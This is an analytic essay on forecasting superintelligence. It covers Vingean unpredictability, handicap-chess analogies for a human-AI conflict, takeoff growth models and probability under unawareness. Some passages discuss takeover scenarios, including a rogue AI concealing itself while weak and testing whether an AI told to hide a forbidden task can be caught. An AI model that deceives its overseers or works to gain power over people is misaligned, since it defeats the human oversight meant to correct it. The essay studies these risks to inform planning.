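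**Without knowing the driver's goal**, the passenger can't name the destination, but he can still expect the car to reach it and to stop for fuel if it runs low, because almost any destination requires fuel. In a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom argued that people could predict more than this. Because they will build the first superintelligences and can influence what these value, he argued, anyone who knew the builders' values could predict much of the result. This works only if the builders succeed in giving the system those values. In a 2025 book that Lawfare reviewed, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

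Even a small misunderstanding of a system's goal can make a forecast wrong. The open-source chess project Leela Chess Zero has versions of its program that start games with pieces missing. The project's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) explains that these versions treat their opponents as strong enough to score half the points, so they often allow early draws against weaker players. With a rook missing, the program performed about 100 Elo points better against titled players than against the whole field. An observer who assumed it was always trying to win would have expected too many wins against the weaker players.

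**Without headroom**, greater intelligence gives neither side an advantage. A superintelligence playing noughts and crosses can only draw with a careful adult, who can also list every move that doesn't lose. In a fair lottery, or a system too chaotic to steer, the forecaster can only use the base rate. Headroom can also disappear during a game. A commenter on *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* points out that engines still misjudge some fortresses, defensive positions that the stronger side can't break. A person who recognises the fortress can predict the result better than the engine.

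A forecaster who doesn't know the rules can't tell which actions are impossible for the agent. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a noughts-and-crosses program that turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. A forecaster who had considered only marks on a grid would have confidently predicted a draw. If the goal is known, a more capable agent is still more likely to find a way to reach it, but the forecaster can't predict the method or its side effects. The agent may not know the rules either, and so may fail to reach its goal, as a driver who is new to a city may fail to find the airport.

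Well-tested physical laws rule out some outcomes. Yampolskiy quotes the example that even an arbitrarily smart agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. Vingean reasoning therefore works well for a system that searches a given program for security flaws, where the goal and most of the rules are fixed. It is much less useful for predicting what a superintelligence would do with a country, where a forecaster may know neither the goal nor the rules.

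### Strategies the observer has not thought of

In chess, an observer can list every legal move. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people cannot think of all the strategies it might use, so the one it chooses may not be on their list. This is unawareness, which is different from being unsure which option on the list is right.

Arbital calls uncontainability strong when the agent relies on facts the observer doesn't know. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would have understood a plan to run cold river water over its surfaces. They would not have understood a sketch of an air conditioner, or recognised it as a better plan, because they did not know that a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands.

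A less capable agent can also be uncontainable if it searches among possibilities that people tend to overlook. Programs that lose to amateurs have beaten the Go engine KataGo by finding an attack that its developers had not prepared for. A surprising strategy is therefore weak evidence of superior intelligence, and planners should allow for surprises from systems below the human level.

Yampolskiy collects arguments on both sides of the dispute over how much of the world is uncontainable in this way. On one side, human psychology is complicated and only partly understood, and people have often been surprised by newly discovered ways to exploit it. People in the tenth century could not have foreseen the methods of the twentieth, although human brains were the same. On the other side, some fields, such as chemistry, seem well understood. The fact that no aliens have reached us is also weak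 evidence against one possible surprise, faster-than-light travel, which would make their absence harder to explain.

The comparison between centuries is evidence that there are strategies we can't imagine, but it is a poor guide to how quickly an AI could find them. People needed a thousand years of experiments, trade and accidents to get from the tenth century to the twentieth. An AI that had to discover new facts might also need many experiments.

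### Approving a successor without knowing its actions

Vinge's principle is that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. According to Arbital, an agent that builds another agent or rewrites its own code therefore has to approve the new design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do.

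They can still approve it by reasoning about all its actions at once. In the language of logic, the successor's actions should appear only inside quantifiers, phrases such as "for every". The builder tries to establish a statement of this form:

For every observation o and every action a, if the successor does a after observing o, then a meets condition S.

The programmers of a chess engine can establish that it always returns a legal move and always picks the move it rates highest, without knowing what any particular move will be. To confirm that the engine will sacrifice its queen on move 23 of a given game, they would have to run it or play as well as it does.

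Yampolskiy's proof doesn't support his conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, because people can know something about every member of a set without being able to list the members. For example, anyone can tell that the product of two even fifty-digit numbers is divisible by four without multiplying them. But in practice, it is very hard to prove such statements about large neural networks, or to write a condition that covers everything people care about. Testing many examples can't replace a proof. KataGo had beaten strong players for years, yet it could still lose to an amateur strategy.

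### Does superior intelligence win real conflicts?

Chess is the standard example of Vingean uncertainty, and some writers use the game as an analogy for a conflict between people and AI. The AI safety communicator Robert Miles argued that the details of such a conflict hardly matter, since an amateur can't expect to beat a grandmaster. The blogger titotal replied in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* that an amateur can win if the grandmaster starts with too few pieces.

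titotal, whose rating is about 1100, would nominally beat Stockfish in one game out of 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. The method was to avoid blunders and trade pieces. By the usual count, titotal began with 39 points of material against 30, a 30% advantage. Trading off all the bishops and knights would leave 27 against 18, a 50% advantage, with fewer pieces for Stockfish to set traps with. But the amount of material was not all that mattered. With Stockfish missing a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to win one, because the extra rook stays in its corner for most of the opening.

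titotal argues that a rogue AI discovered early could face a similar disadvantage, with the world's armies against it and people in control of its electricity. The post also concedes that secrets, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side, and that the experiment can't show what the equivalent of a queen would be.

Stockfish was a poor test of how large a disadvantage intelligence can overcome, because it looks for the objectively best moves, which are not always the most likely to make a weaker opponent go wrong. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that with pieces missing, creating tension matters much more than playing the best moves, even if it means sacrificing more pawns. Leela Chess Zero's handicap programs play this way. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a prize for the first titled player to beat one of them after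 it had given up its queen in return for a knight. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 at blitz, managed it. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura lost by 9.5 to 4.5 with an extra rook.

| Human advantage | Program | Human players | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Stockfish | titotal, about 1100 | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Two bishops | Stockfish | titotal | About half |
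| Rook | Stockfish | titotal | About 2% wins |
| Rook | Leela, slow games | Average rating 2166 | 5 wins, 8 draws, 18 losses |
| Rook | Leela, blitz | Top-50 grandmasters, average 2714 | 9 wins, 11 draws, 39 losses |
| Queen for a knight | Leela, blitz | Xiong | 20 points to 14 |

The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a person with an extra queen now needs to be almost as strong as an International Master, the title just below grandmaster, to break even against its engine in blitz. titotal's rating of 1100 would be far too low. A planner who had measured the value of an extra queen in games against Stockfish would have badly overestimated how safe it made a weak player against Leela.

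These results change how large an advantage in resources must be to outweigh intelligence, but a large enough advantage still does. People also played about 600 Elo points better against Leela in slow games than in blitz, so time is a resource too. The developers had two years to improve the programs, which played over a million games in that time, whereas an AI in a real conflict might get only one attempt.

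The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, make a different objection, that people in a real conflict would have AI tools of their own. The relevant contest is therefore between an AI with long-term plans and people assisted by AI systems that do short tasks, such as writing code. They also expect intelligence to bring diminishing returns in long-term strategy, because chaotic events upset elaborate plans. As evidence, they cite cognitive tests of Swedish men, in which chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors.

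The Swedish scores are weak support because they show that leaders need other qualities besides intelligence, but not that more intelligence wouldn't help them. Among the chief executives, scores rose with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest firms to 0.85 in the largest. The point about tools is stronger, provided that people can trust the tools and the AI's opponents know there is a conflict. Commenters on titotal's post doubt the second condition. Detecting deception is itself a contest of intelligence, and a capable AI would avoid revealing itself while it was weak. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary, Kapoor thinks even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they can wield power, but this would protect people only if they noticed what they were choosing.

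More handicap chess could settle part of this. If better programs keep overcoming larger handicaps, even in slow games, intelligence can make up for more missing material than titotal's experiment suggested. If the break-even point stops moving, that would support titotal. By December 2025, the neural network that Leela used when playing without a rook had not improved for a year, although Leela's search had improved a lot. But chess has no hidden information and no new inventions, so a planner would learn more from tests in unfamiliar games with both, especially if the AI could not practise first.

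Barak and Edelman's own thought experiment, which is closer to the real question, compares a company that has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers to one run entirely by AI. If companies run entirely by AI consistently did better over several years from the same starting capital, that would count heavily against their view, while a lasting tie would support it. Testers could study detection much sooner by instructing an AI to hide a forbidden task while people with weaker AI tools try to catch it. If people kept catching it as the AI improved, titotal's assumption that humanity would discover a rogue system early would be much more believable.

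## Modelling how fast capability could rise

Catching a dangerous system early helps only if people have time to act before it, or its successor, becomes much more capable. That time depends on the speed of takeoff. Nobody has seen a takeoff, so forecasters model it with equations, mostly ones that economists developed to explain technological progress.

### The growth equation

Many of these models reduce to one equation:

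dA/dt = k · A^r

Here A is capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, k sets the initial pace, and the exponent r determines how much the present level affects the rate. If r is 0, capability rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, it rises by the same percentage every year, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and capability in the model reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called singular growth.

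Small differences in r have enormous effects. Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year:

| Years | r = 0.9 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | Infinite |

After one year, the outer curves are within about 6% of the middle one. No existing measure of general capability is precise enough to distinguish them then, and by the time the difference is obvious, most of the growth may have happened.

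Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Bacteria in a dish grow exponentially until food runs short, and an AI system could likewise follow a curve with r above 1 until something stops it. Genewein and colleagues expect such frictions to bend the curve into an S shape long before the date of the singularity. The equation would still be useful if it held while capability rose a thousandfold, even if that took only a year.

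### Where the exponent comes from

Forecasters can't observe r directly, so they derive it from the history of research. The economist Charles Jones proposed this model of technological progress in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. In the AI version it is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a given amount of computing power can do.
- L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
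- λ describes what happens when more people work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work, so Jones assumed that λ is at most 1. If it is 0.5, progress doubles only when the number of researchers quadruples.
- β describes how quickly the easy ideas run out. If β is 0.5 and technology has become four times as good, the same researchers achieve half their former percentage growth.

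With a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth keeps slowing as long as β is above 0. This changes if the software can do the research. The amount of labour is then the available computing power, C, multiplied by the software's efficiency, A. Replacing L with C · A gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays constant, this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth speeds up when λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.5, a β of 0.6 makes r 0.9, and a β of 0.4 makes it 1.1.

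Ord points out that this model describes a growing workforce rather than growing intelligence, because A measures only efficiency. Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors smarter, and notes that nobody has yet modelled this effect.

### Published estimates

Much of the literature estimates the ratio λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once, and also calls it r. Both versions of r cross 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ elsewhere, so a forecaster who takes a figure from a paper has to check which version it is.

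Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. That year, in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated the ratio for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last lies entirely above 1.

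Chan and colleagues calculate what the central estimates would imply after full automation. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes r in the growth equation 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 76% as long as the one before. Training efficiency now doubles roughly every 4.5 months. After nine doublings, which would take about 17 months in total, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The ninth doubling would take about two weeks. The equation then implies infinitely many doublings in less than two more months, so it must stop describing reality by then.

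The estimate of λ looks too high. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, when duplicated work should hold the figure to 2 at most. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from something else that grew at the same time, most obviously computing power. If λ is 1 and the ratio is right, r falls to 1.28, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. That change is fairly small, but the ratio may be too high for the same reason. Chan and colleagues note that some software improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when developers have a lot of computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, the returns could be lower than in the past.

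Other errors may make the estimates too low, since most leave out gains from later training and from the tools that developers build around a model. The figures for research labour come from counting people who published papers in a field, which could bias the estimates either way. Ho and Whitfill describe the measures of both inputs and outputs as very imperfect and call for experiments.

### Why generation time matters

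The growth equation assumes that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. The generation time is how long one round of AI improving AI takes, and Ord argues that whether growth can be singular depends largely on it.

In the equation with r = 2, k = 1 per year and A starting at 1, capability reaches infinity after one year. If improvement instead comes in yearly rounds that each add A² to A, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five years. This growth is extremely fast, but capability never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

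Ord proves that growth in rounds is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds can finish before some date.
2. The gains add up without limit.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n years. The rounds shrink towards zero length, but their total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, has no upper limit, so there is no singularity however large the gains are. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, all the rounds finish within about 101 years, and capability reaches infinity even if the nth round adds only 1/n to it.

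The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple version in 1985. Suppose that AI researchers run on computers and work on making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4, speed becomes infinite at year 4.

If no doubling can take less than 0.25 years, the researchers reach that floor with the fourth doubling. From then on there are four doublings a year, so speed grows 16-fold a year. Other floors give very different results, starting from a speed of 1:

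| Shortest possible doubling | Growth once at the floor | Speed at year 4 | Speed at year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | None reached | Infinite | – |
| 3 months | 16-fold a year | 32 | About 540 million |
| 6 months | 4-fold a year | 16 | 65,536 |
| 1 year | 2-fold a year | 8 | 512 |

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite its own supporting software in seconds, but that changes only a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains would soon run out. A better method of pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Frontier training runs can last three months or more, while the third doubling in Chan and colleagues' projection already takes 2.6 months. Both figures can be right, because one run could bring several doublings and developers can improve a model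 between runs. Even so, training time could become a constraint within the first year.

If the time needed to develop each generation of AI could not fall below some minimum, a takeoff would happen in stages. Progress would continue at the pace that human researchers set, speed up as AI shortened each generation, settle into a steady but much faster exponential, and finally level off at some ceiling. Ord adds that even without a singularity, a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous enough, since it would bring a decade of progress every year.

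### Why a few years of data cannot settle it

Even perfect measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth will be singular, because that depends on the returns at every future level of capability. Weak returns now could give way to strong ones later, or the reverse. The measured value of r helps predict future growth only if the growth equation has the right form.

Ord shows that the growth rate of capability can keep rising without leading to a singularity, although under the standard equation a rising rate means that r is above 1 and a singularity is coming. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would still be finite on every date. The same is true if dA/dt is proportional to A · log(A), which might happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number grew. Ray Kurzweil, the writer most associated with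 the word "singularity", preferred this form because it avoids infinite growth.

Ord still counts measured returns above 1 as evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as evidence against one. Forecasters should also look at whether returns are rising or falling, and at how far generation times could shrink. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report them.

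### Yudkowsky and Christiano on sudden and gradual takeoff

These models can produce either a sudden takeoff or a gradual one, so the long dispute between Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is mostly about which kind of evidence to trust.

Christiano made the gradual view precise in 2018. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years would still be very fast, at about 19% growth a year. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and many people will be trying to profit from it. Each step would therefore be small, and its effects would show up in the economy.

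Yudkowsky replies that a smooth change in the cause can produce a sudden change in the effect. He has compared takeoff to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists added uranium and graphite layer by layer, and the reaction kept dying out until each fission led, on average, to slightly more than one further fission. The exponent r has a similar threshold at 1. He also points to human evolution, in which brains only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's led to cities and spacecraft. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology. AI companies are selecting for useful abilities at every step, so he thinks they are less likely to miss such a large gain.

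Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about which measures of progress have to be smooth. Language models' scores at predicting text have improved steadily with scale, but nobody could tell from those scores when a model would start to write useful programs. Yudkowsky argues that the important events are milestones of this kind, and that nobody can predict their timing from smooth curves. Christiano is willing to make predictions about revenue and benchmark scores, and asks anyone who thinks these are the wrong quantities to name better ones. This seems a fair request, because a theory that predicts sudden jumps is very hard to test if nobody has defined in advance what will jump.

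They did find one test. In 2021, Christiano put about 8% on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is weak evidence, since both thought a gold unlikely.

The evidence since then is mixed. METR's time horizon has risen fairly smoothly, as Christiano would expect, though its doubling time shortened from about seven months to about three. The economy has been slower to respond. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. AI has surpassed leading mathematicians on some famous problems before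 producing a visible economic boom, which fits Yudkowsky's picture somewhat better. This doesn't refute Christiano, because world output has not yet doubled within four years or within one.

### Chollet's and Thorstad's arguments against an explosion

Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, that a mind can't improve itself without limit because most of its ability comes from outside it. People solve problems with language, books, tools and the help of others, so he expected a better brain in the same surroundings to achieve only somewhat more. He noted that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely have exceptional achievements. He also argued that because no individual could design a human-level AI alone, there is no reason to expect that one AI could design a better one alone.

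This is a good argument against a single program that rewrites itself in isolation. It is weaker against an AI company, whose systems can already use most of what people have written and could run in enormous numbers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that models produce about 500,000 tokens on tasks that take up to a working day. If future systems matched expert researchers at the same cost per token, they estimate, that output would equal the work of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. If intelligence belongs mainly to civilisations, a group this large might count as one.

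Chollet also argues that self-improving systems already exist and have not exploded. Science produces tools that improve science, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially. Yet he judges that progress has been roughly linear, because each advance makes the next one harder or exposes a new bottleneck. But whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it, as with chess ratings. AI software, at least, has improved exponentially on one natural scale. Cunningham and colleagues note that the computing power needed to match GPT-2's skill at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

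Thorstad's objection that good ideas get harder to find is about β, and he is probably right that β is above 0 almost everywhere. But an explosion requires only that λ be larger than β. Better AI software creates more AI researchers, and this loop could offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Drug research has no such loop because better drugs don't create more chemists.

His semiconductor example even supports the opposite conclusion. Because the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, companies needed about 18 times the research effort, or 4.2 doublings, to keep up the same pace of improvement. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or some 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of output, far above the threshold of 1. Even when a field's research productivity falls dramatically, its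 returns can still be high enough that an explosion would follow if its products could do the research. This comparison overstates the case for an explosion, because the effort includes spending on equipment as well as people, and extra AI researchers would not bring extra equipment.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting, and that an explosion would run into physical limits and bottlenecks. Whether the gains are linear again depends on the scale used to measure them. Physical limits must stop any explosion eventually, but the known ones are far away. Bottlenecks are a more serious problem.

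### The compute bottleneck and other obstacles

Researchers need chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went into the final training of its models. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If 20 million artificial researchers replaced a few thousand human ones without any new chips, each would have thousands of times less computing power for experiments than a human researcher has today.

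Time spent waiting for experiments could limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a project spends 40% of its time on thinking and coding and 60% on waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the whole project becomes only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the thinking and coding took no time at all, the project would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

AI could also choose better experiments. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same results as the best human experts with less than half the computing time. If experiments went 2.3 times as fast and thinking ten times as fast, the project would go 3.3 times as fast. Better judgment about experiments would help more than any further gain in thinking speed, though it would not remove the bottleneck.

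It is also unclear whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate from company data how well research labour can replace computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues explain that the limited data suggest software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software would not solve this by itself, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest runs by the same factor. The bottleneck is much weaker if researchers can reliably extrapolate from small models to large ones. They already do so for some purposes, but for some methods, success on small models is weak evidence about large ones.

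Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could test this directly by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Because this experiment would be expensive, they also suggest cheaper options. One is to use AI systems instead of human staff for the extra labour. Another is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

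AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. If training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one a thousand times cheaper but can't improve the other, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates as though an explosion had begun, then stalls when the part AI can't improve accounts for nearly all the cost. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models cheaper to run, and less in designing new kinds of network.

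Data could be another obstacle. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. In biology, learning which attempts succeed might require slow and costly laboratory experiments. An acceleration within AI research could therefore be barely noticeable in medicine.

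If software alone is not enough, revenue from more capable AI could pay for more chips and data, which would make AI more capable again. Davidson and colleagues found in 2026 that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks stayed hard to automate. But factories take years to build, so this route would be slower and easier to see coming.

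### How much AI speeds up AI research now

The published figures all point upwards, though they measure different things:

| What was measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Technical workers' own estimates of their productivity gain, in a METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Productivity gain reported for Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times as many |
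| AI's share of approved code at Anthropic, January 2025 to May 2026 | From a few per cent to over 80% |
| Share of research and development work at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level supervision, March to August 2026 | From 1% to 26% |

None of these figures measures the speed-up of AI progress itself. Engineers who produce eight times as much code don't make eight times as many discoveries, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems from OpenAI's research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. The increase from 1% to 26% is the most striking, because it describes whole pieces of work and happened in five months.

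Cunningham and colleagues use such reports to test whether progress could keep speeding up without more people or chips. Their test uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale made by benchmark stitching.

1. Making software 2.7 times as efficient raises the index by about 6.5 points.
2. Research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so a given increase in effort brings an equal increase in efficiency.
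3. The loop therefore sustains itself if 6.5 more points make AI research at least 2.7 times as productive. That requires a gain of about 15% per point.
4. Reports from engineers imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

By this estimate, AI progress has not yet reached self-sustaining acceleration, though the gain per point has been rising. Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9%, each improvement leads to another about 58% as large, and so on. If the percentages stayed constant, progress would eventually be about 2.4 times as fast as the same people and chips could achieve without the feedback.

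The threshold of 15% depends heavily on step 2. If each doubling of effort brings 1.9 doublings of efficiency, the highest of the central estimates from Ho and Whitfill, the threshold falls to about 8%, and AI has already passed it. The threshold could also be higher than 15%, because each unit of research effort achieves less if effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. It may be, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power that went to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. We therefore can't tell from the present data which side of the threshold AI is on. Companies could narrow this down by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

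### Reporting a speed forecast as a range over models

A forecast of takeoff speed that uses a single model hides the largest source of uncertainty, which is the choice of model. Suppose that a government asks how quickly AI software could improve after AI has fully automated AI research. A forecaster could start every model from the same observation, such as the present doubling of training efficiency every 4.5 months, and change only the assumptions in dispute:

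| Model | Gain after two years | Time to become about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9 | 26-fold | 63 months |
| r = 1 | 40-fold | 45 months |
| r = 1.39, no doubling shorter than three months | About 160-fold | 32 months |
| r = 1.39, no doubling shorter than one month | Nearly 30,000-fold | 19 months |
| r = 1.39, no floor | Infinite after 19 months | 18 months |

The right-hand column is better to report. The gains after two years range from 26-fold to infinity, and their average is infinite even if the last model gets very little weight. The times range only from 18 to 63 months, and a planner can compare them with the time it takes to pass a law or build a laboratory.

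The forecaster should state what each model assumes and which evidence would count against it. Data from a company on its generation times would help to decide between the last three rows, while a randomised experiment on computing power would help more in estimating r. The forecaster should also vary the starting pace. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year (a doubling every 7.6 months) and cite another estimate of tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months). In the models without a floor, all the times in the table change in the same proportion, so the 18 months could be anything from 14 to 30.

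All these figures describe a period that begins with full automation, so forecasters have to estimate the date of that event separately. The figures also measure efficiency, and converting efficiency into capability is another uncertain step. If the past relationship holds, a thousandfold gain in efficiency adds about 45 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, but nobody knows what a system 45 points above today's best could do.

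## Assigning probabilities when the list of possibilities is incomplete

The takeoff models give estimates of 18 to 63 months for AI to become a thousand times as efficient, but they don't show which estimate is most likely to be right. A government deciding how much to spend on preparing for the fast case needs some idea of how likely each one is. It also has to allow for the chance that all of the models are wrong.

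### Risk, deep uncertainty and unawareness

Under risk, the planner knows what could happen and how likely each outcome is. Suppose two chess engines, both far above human level, have played each other thousands of times and one leads by 400 Elo points. The stronger engine has about a 91% chance of winning the next decisive game.

Under deep uncertainty, analysts cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. One example is whether AI research would keep accelerating once AI did all of it. Forecasters can describe both possibilities, but the evidence doesn't settle whether the exponent r is above or below 1.

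Unawareness means not having thought of some of the possibilities. In 2021, someone listing the ways KataGo might lose a game of Go would probably have left out the cyclic attack. The example has to come from the past because anyone who can name a possibility is already aware of it.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count people as aware of a possibility only if they could take it into account in the decision at hand without more evidence or reflection. People can be unaware in this sense because of a lapse of attention or because they lack a concept. A lapse of attention is much easier to fix, since a colleague or a checklist can remind a forecaster of a familiar possibility. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the climate effects of burning coal instead played no part in the decision. Few people knew of those effects until the 1970s, so few colleagues could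 have pointed them out.

### Why equal weights give contradictory answers

Under the principle of indifference, a forecaster gives every possibility the same probability when nothing seems to favour one over another. The result depends on how the possibilities are listed. Suppose a forecaster has no idea whether AI will stop improving soon after it reaches the level of the best human experts. A plateau gets a probability of one half if the list is "plateau" and "no plateau", but one third if the list is "plateau", "slow rise" and "fast rise", even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. The forecaster could make a plateau look as unlikely as they wished by dividing "fast rise" into more varieties.

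The same problem arises with numbers. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the doubling time of AI efficiency will be between 2 and 10 months. Spreading the probability evenly over that range gives a 25% chance that it will be under 4 months. But a doubling time of 2 to 10 months equals 1.2 to 6 doublings a year, and spreading the probability evenly over doublings per year raises that chance to 62.5%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example from climate science, where researchers can describe the ice in clouds by how long it stays up or by how fast it falls, and spreading the probability evenly over one measure spreads it unevenly over the other.

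Equal weights work for dice because the faces are physically alike, which is evidence about how a die will land. A plateau and a fast rise have no such symmetry. A better method is to estimate the probability of a plateau first, using evidence about ceilings and research returns, and then divide the remaining probability among the other possibilities. If the estimate for a plateau changes when someone rewrites the rest of the list, it was based on how the list was written rather than on evidence.

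### Allowing for a wrong model

A probability that does rest on evidence still comes from an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | ¬A) · P(¬A)

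- X is the catastrophe, or any other event of interest.
- A means that the argument is sound, and ¬A that it is not.
- P(X | A) is the figure in the report, and P(X | ¬A) is the chance of X if the argument has a flaw.

Suppose a report argues that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. If the argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave one chance in a thousand of catastrophe, the total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the report's argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

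Models of AI are far less reliable than that. Suppose a takeoff model gives a 1% chance that AI will become a thousand times as efficient within 18 months of full automation. A planner thinks the model has a probability of 0.8 of being sound, and that the chance of such a fast takeoff is 15% if it isn't. Then:

0.01 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.008 + 0.030 = 0.038

The total is 3.8%, and almost four fifths of it comes from the second term. Refining the model until it gives 0.5% instead of 1% would lower the total only to 3.4%, whereas changing the 15% to 30% would raise it to 6.8%. The planner should therefore spend more effort on studying how the model could be wrong than on making its output more precise.

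Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance that an argument is sound by assessing its background theory, the model built on that theory, and the calculations. For a takeoff forecast, the theory might be that AI research follows an equation like Jones's. The model includes the chosen exponent and the shortest generation time, and the calculations include the computer code. If the theory has a 90% chance of being adequate, the model has a 90% chance of being adequate given the theory, and the calculations have a 99% chance of being correct, multiplying these gives the argument about an 80% chance of being sound.

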